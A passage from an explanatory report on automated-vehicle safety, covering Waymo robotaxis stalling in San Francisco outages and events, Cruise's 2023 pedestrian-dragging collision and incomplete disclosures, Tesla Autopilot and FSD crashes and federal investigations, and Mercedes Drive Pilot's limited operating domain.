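By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it could react sooner. It could also mark a region as having a power cut. Cars in that region then have stronger evidence that a signal is really dark, so they should need to send fewer requests. In the invented example, halving the requests brings demand back below capacity without any hiring.

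This remedy gives up some of the protection that the checks provided. A car that crosses without confirmation relies on its own reading of a junction where pedestrians and other drivers may be behaving unpredictably. That risk is more reasonable during the power cut, because the car is much less likely to mistakenly judge a traffic light to be dark when the whole district has lost power.

Waymo also trained more of its hotline staff, began sorting problems by urgency and improved its staffing for major incidents. At the March hearing it apologised for the communication failures, but would not say how many extra staff it had or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Since July 2026, state rules have required companies to connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds.

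### The Fourth of July and after

The next big test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to the northern waterfront to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The tow trucks got caught in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The city had restricted where the cars could go that night, but this did not prevent the jam.

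At one junction, a line of robotaxis sat behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. Human drivers behind them gradually realised the cars would not move and overtook them one by one, according to a resident quoted in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026).

Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It also cited unplanned road closures in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. This explanation has some merit. Kucera (2026) argues in *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit* that the city moved the fireworks to an area with no rail service and too few buses, and human drivers also sat in traffic for hours. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that one of the loudest complaints about the robotaxis came from Uber, a competitor. But the overtaking drivers show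 that some of the blockage was avoidable. Waymo's remedies for dark signals could not help a car waiting behind another stationary car.

Waymo reacted faster to the next power cut. When that outage affected traffic signals on 18 July, the company paused part of its San Francisco service on its own initiative, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. The pause kept cars from blocking the streets, but it also makes the episode weak evidence that they can now cross an area without power unaided.

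Since then, the city and Waymo have relied heavily on restricting where and when the cars run. In October, San Francisco barred robotaxis from much of the northern waterfront during the daytime events of Fleet Week, an annual naval celebration. On 18 November, several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets before Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When forecasters predicted heavy rain and unusually high tides for the following week, Waymo agreed to pause service before the storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

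Pausing service in advance works for a parade or a forecast storm, but an earthquake would come without warning, with hundreds of cars already on the road. In Insurance Journal (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the power cut by requiring proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Lurie has since asked the state to require companies to share live data with cities and demonstrate that their cars can cope with large events.

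Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission in January that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. The delayed ambulance already made that claim hard to accept, and the Fourth of July made it harder. Waymo replied to Lurie that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Those successes show that crowds alone don't stop the cars from working, but they are little evidence of how the cars would handle an emergency that nobody has planned for.

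### Cars that fail together

The cars arguably stayed inside their operational design domain on 20 December, because Waymo had designed them to cross junctions with dark signals. But the design also relied on prompt answers from staff, and that condition failed for the whole fleet at once. If prompt answers count as part of the domain, hundreds of cars could leave it together even if nothing unusual happened on their own streets.

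Such exits are correlated: when one car exits, others are more likely to exit too. Estimates that treat the cars as independent miss this. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 is stuck 1% of the time. If the cars get stuck independently, about eight are stuck at any moment, and the chance of finding 50 stuck at once is practically zero. The average is also eight if the whole fleet runs perfectly 99% of the time and stops completely for the other 1%, but only this second fleet would ever paralyse a city.

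The average also understates the harm, because harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Traffic can usually get round one stopped car, but ten in a row can block a fire engine and trap the tow truck sent to remove them.

A company's automated cars run the same software and wait for answers from the same small pool of staff. Human drivers are also affected by events such as power cuts, and they cause jams too, but they don't share these dependencies. SFMTA therefore wants emergency planning requirements to increase with the size of a company's fleet, and it wants companies to test their plans in exercises with city agencies. Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet would keep the queue for answers from getting longer, but there would still be more cars on San Francisco's streets that can stop at the same moment.

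## The Cruise collision of October 2023: harm caused by pulling over

A robotaxi that stops in traffic blocks the road, so companies usually design their cars to pull over if they can. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had offered driverless rides in the city since 2021.

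Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, after removing confidential details from the engineering report.

### The collision, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the lane nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walked through the robotaxi's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

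The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her. The first two speeds were read off a graph in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), and the rest are Exponent's figures.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the approaching Nissan | 15.0 mph |
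| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
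| 5.8 | It detects a wheel problem and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It started about half a second too late. Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation, which leaves 2.1 seconds between the Nissan hitting her and the last moment the robotaxi could have braked in time.

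Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. It estimated that a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's driving before the Nissan hit her. It accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because it predicted she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down, or take other necessary action, for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's.

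The Nissan's driver, who fled, was mainly responsible for putting the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi. But the robotaxi's own software caused it to move again after it stopped.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, which side of the car had been struck, and how severe the impact was, then chose whether to stay put or pull over. In this case, the software classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a move to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. Its designers presumably reasoned that someone hit by the side of a car is unlikely to be lying in front of it.

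The software located the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore put her position beside the car.

The software had also stopped consistently recognising her as a pedestrian, but the decision to pull over resulted from its error about her location. The recognition failure did not affect that decision because, after a collision, the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a possible person.

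A mistake in Cruise's map also contributed to the car pulling over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to pull over even after a side impact. However, the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was pulling over. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

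The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which made the left rear wheel spin. The software detected that this wheel was turning differently from the others, treated the difference as a fault, and stopped the car early. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Leaving the lane after a collision is sensible only if the way is clear and nobody is under the car. Cruise had built in an exception for people hit by the front of the car, but it depended on the software correctly locating the person. Emergency braking requires much less information. The robotaxi braked because it detected something in the road ahead, although it could not reliably identify what. To move again safely, it had to establish that nobody was in front of or underneath it, including in areas its lidar did not cover.

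Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane until somebody checks. Moving the car after the collision is then justified only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. A car that has just hit something and lost track of a nearby pedestrian cannot reasonably estimate the chance to be that low.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation and adds that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Waiting for staff would leave more cars stopped in traffic, and the wait could be long during an event like San Francisco's power cut. But collisions with pedestrians are rare enough that staff could answer those requests first.

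### The software recall

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023 because a car could pull over when it should stay still, particularly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. To fix the defect, Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new software would make that decision, so it is unclear whether the software locates people better, stays put when uncertain, or both.

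Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the collision an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Cruise estimated that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars drove in early 2026, would have one such collision every two and a half to 25 weeks.

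### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting early press reports, which wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer wrote in an internal chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had learned of this before the company began briefing officials that morning.

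Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and then answer questions. They did not plan to mention the dragging themselves.

| Authority | On 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. It sent the full video that afternoon. | Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports and included it in the third, on 3 November. |
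| California DMV | Cruise did not mention the dragging. Most of its staff present said they played the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop. | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October. |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise described the collision by telephone without mentioning the dragging. | On 19 October, Cruise sent the video and a written account that mentioned pulling over but not dragging. |
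| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly. Officials asked about the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it. | |

Two employees recalled an engineer telling the DMV that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Officials would know the term, but they could not learn from it that the car had dragged someone while trying to reach that state.

Cruise staff falsely told reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the woman. They kept saying this into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior communications staff knew it was untrue. The video they showed reporters ended before the car dragged her.

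Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad coordination and "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and answered the city's questions about the dragging, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

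There is also evidence against this conclusion. The movement appears as the "biggest issue candidly" in notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA's briefing, yet nobody raised it at the briefing. Employees later described colleagues as relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators. Its clients included Cruise and GM, as Bryant Walker Smith points out for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

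The software failure that led the car to drag the woman was a separate problem from Cruise's failure to give regulators a full account of the collision. Cruise would have owed them that account even if its software had been much better.

But Cruise's silence added to the danger from the software. On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify doing so. Cruise kept running driverless cars for another 23 days, and for much of that time the DMV did not know enough to judge that decision.

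### Suspension, penalties and GM's withdrawal

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, for two reasons. The car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's other cars would respond to accidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement, which the DMV learned about from another government agency. To regain the permits, Cruise had to explain the cause, show that it had tested its changes, and account for the missing information. Cruise paused driverless operation everywhere on 26 October.

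Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The later fines mainly concerned disclosure. Cruise had offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000, but the final penalty in 2024 was $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September over the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission makes Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent much harder to accept.

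In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and moved its technical work to driver assistance, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The collision was therefore not the only reason, but the suspension had kept Cruise's cars from earning fares while competitors expanded.

### Can a robotaxi always stop safely?

At least four conditions must be met before a robotaxi can be considered safe on the grounds that its task is bounded and it can always stop when something goes wrong.

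1. The system detects that it needs to stop.
2. The brakes, steering and other necessary equipment still work.
3. The system knows where it is, what lies between it and the stopping place, and whether anyone is touching the car or underneath it.
4. The stopping place is safer than the alternatives, both for the car's passengers and for other people.

Cruise's car met the first two conditions, since it detected the collision and Exponent found no contributing hardware failure. It could also have met the fourth, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit. It did not meet the third, because it misjudged the woman's location and mislabeled the lane, and these errors led it to leave an acceptable stopping place.

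Cruise could instead have had its cars stay still whenever they were uncertain. That rule would have prevented the dragging, and it is a good default on slow city streets. But it would be dangerous on a railway crossing, in rising floodwater or in a fast freeway lane, where a stationary car may be in more danger than a moving one. To use this rule safely, a car would still have to recognise which of these places it is in.

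An automated car still depends on knowing its surroundings when it reaches a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that SAE International's term, despite its name, does not require the lowest possible risk, and a car can be stable and stopped while a person is trapped beneath it.

Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision without waiting for staff confirmation, so they need a reliable way to tell when someone may be trapped.

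## Tesla and Mercedes: limits left to the driver and limits enforced by the car

A robotaxi company has to keep its cars inside a domain because nobody on board can take over. A private car has a driver, and Tesla and Mercedes-Benz have relied on the driver very differently. Tesla tells customers where its driver assistance is unsuitable and mostly leaves them to comply. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road, but only in slow traffic on approved motorways. Tesla's approach led to a recall of two million cars. Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from its newest models, citing weak demand and high costs.

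### Limits in the manual

Tesla's basic system, Autopilot, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2, so the driver must supervise at all times. In its manual, Tesla has long described Autopilot's steering feature as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic.

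In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a divided highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, which had occasional intersections, but the software allowed it at up to 90 mph, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). Fortune (2017) reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faulted the driver for not paying attention, but also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road. The NTSB recommended that carmakers make such systems unavailable on roads they are not designed for.

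This is one of the easiest limits to enforce, because a car with satellite positioning and a map can work out what kind of road it is on. General Motors already did so with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that works only on roads the company has mapped. Tesla did not respond to the recommendations for four years, NTSB's chair complained in a letter covered by Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. Other carmakers had replied quickly, and a nearly identical crash had happened in the meantime, according to Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*

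A jury considered the same design choice in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, and badly injured him. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chosen not to block it elsewhere. Tesla replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

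In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Because the driver was pressing the accelerator, the crash is a poor test of how well Autopilot brakes. That matters less to the argument about limiting Autopilot to certain roads, since a map limit would have made Autopilot unavailable before the driver dropped his phone. He might still have reached for the phone without Autopilot.

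### The crashes behind the 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. It reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

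| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, and 14 people died in them.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) uses video and vehicle data to report how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

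The slippery-road crashes are closer to ordinary exits from the operational design domain. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in those conditions, but the system stayed on. In the third group, turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, and some drivers apparently didn't realise this. Other carmakers' systems paused while the driver steered and resumed afterwards. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

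In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy added warnings and checks on the driver but did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the agency had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software and that, according to Tesla, owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it.

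NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the remedy on nearly 99% of the recalled cars by January 2026. Any remaining weakness therefore lies in the remedy itself.

None of these counts is a crash rate. Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The investigation is strong evidence that drivers had often stopped supervising before they crashed, but it does not establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because the data leave out crashes the system prevented.

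### Can a supervising driver replace a domain?

According to Jalopnik, Tesla has argued that Autopilot needs no limits on where people use it because a Level 2 system requires an attentive driver. The argument has some merit because a driver can judge conditions that no engineer thought to list, such as smoke from a burning warehouse. Fixed limits would also deny a tired driver on a country road the lane-keeping that might prevent a crash.

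The argument fails if drivers stop paying attention, and people are poor at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. In 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 volunteers who were each filmed driving a borrowed car for four weeks. Ten had a Volvo that could steer itself along a lane. After a month with this system, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

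IIHS later gave 14 people a Tesla for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. As they learned the pattern of the warnings, they let fewer escalate, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around each one. Both samples were small, though people who know they are being filmed are probably more careful than usual.

Before the Autopilot recall, Tesla's system checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing slight force on the steering wheel. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for attention. A driver can pass such a check by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a message.

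Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous if it leads the driver to pay less attention. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who has learned to distrust it, catches 99% of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. An improved system makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches only 80%, so one gets through every 50,000 miles. The car is now twice as dangerous, although the software is ten times as reliable. These numbers are invented, and a good enough system would eventually make up for the driver's reduced attention, but a company cannot assume that each improvement makes the car and driver safer together.

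Tesla has also weakened its case for relying on attentive drivers instead of a restricted domain. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked the company to account for 15 statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla had written that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while driving with a new version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A footnote on Tesla's website says that active supervision is required, but telling drivers they may text is inconsistent with relying on their attention.

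NBC News found 43 videos that seem to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from this year, according to *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* (2026). Videos posted online can't show how common this is, and some may be staged.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If the driver was telling the truth, the software missed the closure and the driver monitoring failed to keep him awake.

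### Glare, dust and red lights

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

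NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. It reports that Tesla's FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash in June 2024 and began work on a software update the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

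A driver can see fog but cannot tell how badly it is impairing the cameras, so even an attentive driver may intervene too late unless the car warns that it has reached its limit. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem with glare, but almost a year later the agency still did not know which cars had the new processing. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

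The other inquiry concerns traffic violations, most of which do not depend on unusual conditions. When it opened in October 2025, it covered about 2.9 million cars and 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since addressed the problem there. Other drivers reported that FSD had moved into oncoming lanes.

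These cases show a different weakness in relying on the driver. An attentive driver can brake for a lorry that has been in view for ten seconds, but may have almost no time to react if the car suddenly moves into an opposing lane. The agency is therefore examining whether drivers had enough warning to supervise. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (October 2026) still listed the red-light and wrong-lane reports among the matters under federal review.

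Outsiders have trouble following the most serious cases. In November, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes from federal records in which many details were blacked out (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). A system may be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and without those details nobody outside Tesla and the agency can check whether it did.

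### Drive Pilot's narrow domain

Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, so the driver could do something else, such as watch a film, until the car issued a request to take over. Mercedes became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for such a system in December 2021 and began selling it in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It reached American customers in 2023.

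- Roads: certain sections of highway in California and Nevada.
- Speed: up to 40 mph.
- Weather and light: clear weather, in daylight.
- Traffic: a vehicle ahead to follow.

The first three limits come from Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, and the last from dientuungdung.vn's *Vì sao Mercedes tạm dừng tính năng lái tự động*. In Germany, Mercedes started with a limit of 60 km/h and later raised it to 95 km/h.

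Drive Pilot would not switch on unless every condition was met. The car used a map to check that the road was permitted, and checked the other conditions with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, lidar, a wheel-arch sensor that detected water and microphones that picked up sirens. If rain began while the driver was watching a film in a traffic jam, the car would detect it and alert the driver to take over. The driver would have up to ten seconds to respond, during which the car would keep driving and the warnings would become more urgent. If the driver did nothing, perhaps because of a medical emergency, the car would brake to a controlled stop and switch on its hazard lights.

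While Drive Pilot is on, responsibility for the driving passes from the driver to the system, as auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* explains. Mercedes could therefore be liable for a crash its software caused, though a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be at fault. At Level 2, a carmaker that lets people use its system on an unsuitable road can argue in court that the driver should have been watching. Mercedes gave up much of that defence, so it had a strong reason to keep the domain narrow and enforce its limits.

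Like Waymo's cars at closed lanes, Drive Pilot could still miss a limit that it had to perceive. But its 60 km/h speed limit made such mistakes less dangerous, because a car at that speed has less than a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h.

### What the limits cost

The limits also made Drive Pilot much less useful. It didn't work on an open motorway, at night or in the rain. American customers bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year. A commuter who could use it for 20 minutes a day on 100 days a year would get about 33 hours of use, at $75 an hour before the cost of the hardware. FSD costs $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, and works on far more roads, but drivers can't watch a film while using it.

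Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS this year. Its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, says the company was too early and had to work out what customers wanted, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. Hardware was another reason. Mercedes had ended its contract with its lidar supplier, which later went bankrupt. The old computer also could not have supported a top speed even 5 km/h higher, *auto motor und sport* reports. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that customers will always reject an enforced domain.

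In its place Mercedes is promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Motor1 reports that Mercedes will skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4 some time after 2030. But according to Auto.cz, the company's head of driver assistance said in June that it was not giving up Level 3. Auto.cz also describes a planned Level 3 version that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. Burzer discussed such a version in October, so a return to Level 3 seems more likely than not, though Mercedes has announced no date.

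Drive Pilot's fate had more to do with how few conditions its domain covered than with strict enforcement. When it works correctly, enforcement blocks only uses that the maker has already told customers to avoid. If Tesla's advice about suitable roads was correct, blocking Autopilot elsewhere would have deprived customers of nothing they were supposed to have. If Autopilot was safe and valuable on those other roads, Tesla should have changed the advice. The main drawback of enforcement is that the system will sometimes be unavailable in suitable conditions, for instance because a map is outdated or a sensor misreads spray as rain.

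A Level 2 system can have a wide domain and still enforce it, as the NTSB proposed in 2017. The driver would keep supervising, and the system would not operate on roads or in weather that its maker had ruled out. This would have addressed the Williston crash for very little money. It would not have saved inattentive drivers on suitable motorways, who also need effective monitoring.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the Cybercab

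Tesla also adopted a fixed domain once it planned to carry passengers without a driver, although it had advertised FSD as working wherever it was available. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars inside a mapped boundary. Under the early terms, Tesla did not serve the airport or run between midnight and 6 a.m., and could suspend rides in bad weather.

Tesla started its robotaxi service with an employee in each car, usually in the front passenger seat, who could stop the trip. In January 2026 it began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car. Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. The Model Y robotaxis, which now operate in parts of Texas and Florida, still have a steering wheel and pedals, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

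By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA, with the descriptions withheld as confidential. That number alone does not show whether the cars drive badly, because it includes minor contacts and a reader cannot tell who was at fault. Most of the cars had an employee on board, who may have prevented other crashes. A fair comparison with Waymo would need the miles driven without that employee and a human benchmark for the same streets.

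On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin. The two-seat car has no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so passengers cannot take over. The launch was small, with 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026).

News of a federal investigation came the next day, although NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists it as opened on the launch date. The investigation covers about 1,000 cars and concerns their equipment, not how they drive. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal standards, and the agency is examining how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without controls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had instead obtained an exemption in August for its own cars without controls.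 Exemptions limit a manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year, so Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid needing one. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply.

On 9 October, NHTSA opened a review of a separate complaint, a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. A school zone's limit applies only at certain times, so a robotaxi that relies on the ordinary speed limit stored in its map would drive too fast when children are arriving.

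## Learned end-to-end driving and foundation models in the car

Developers can build driving software by dividing the task into stages and specifying what each stage passes to the next, or they can train one large system on recorded driving until it turns sensor data into a suitable path. The industry has been moving towards training, which changes how developers determine the operational design domain. Developers who specify each skill can list the conditions they had in mind, but those who train a system on examples have to test it to find out where it drives well.

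### From separate stages to joint training

In the older, modular design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a label, position and speed. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go, and planning software chooses the car's path. *Waymo's EMMA*, a talk by a Waymo researcher (Hwang, 2025), describes the company's robotaxi system this way.

Engineers can test and debug each stage separately, but information gets lost between them. Suppose a boy at the kerb is staring at his phone and about to step out. If the perception stage passes on only "pedestrian, standing, 12 metres ahead", the later stages cannot take the phone into account. Engineers could add a field for phones, but only if they anticipated the need. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *EMMA* that the interfaces between stages may not suit new scenarios because experts design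 them for particular ones.

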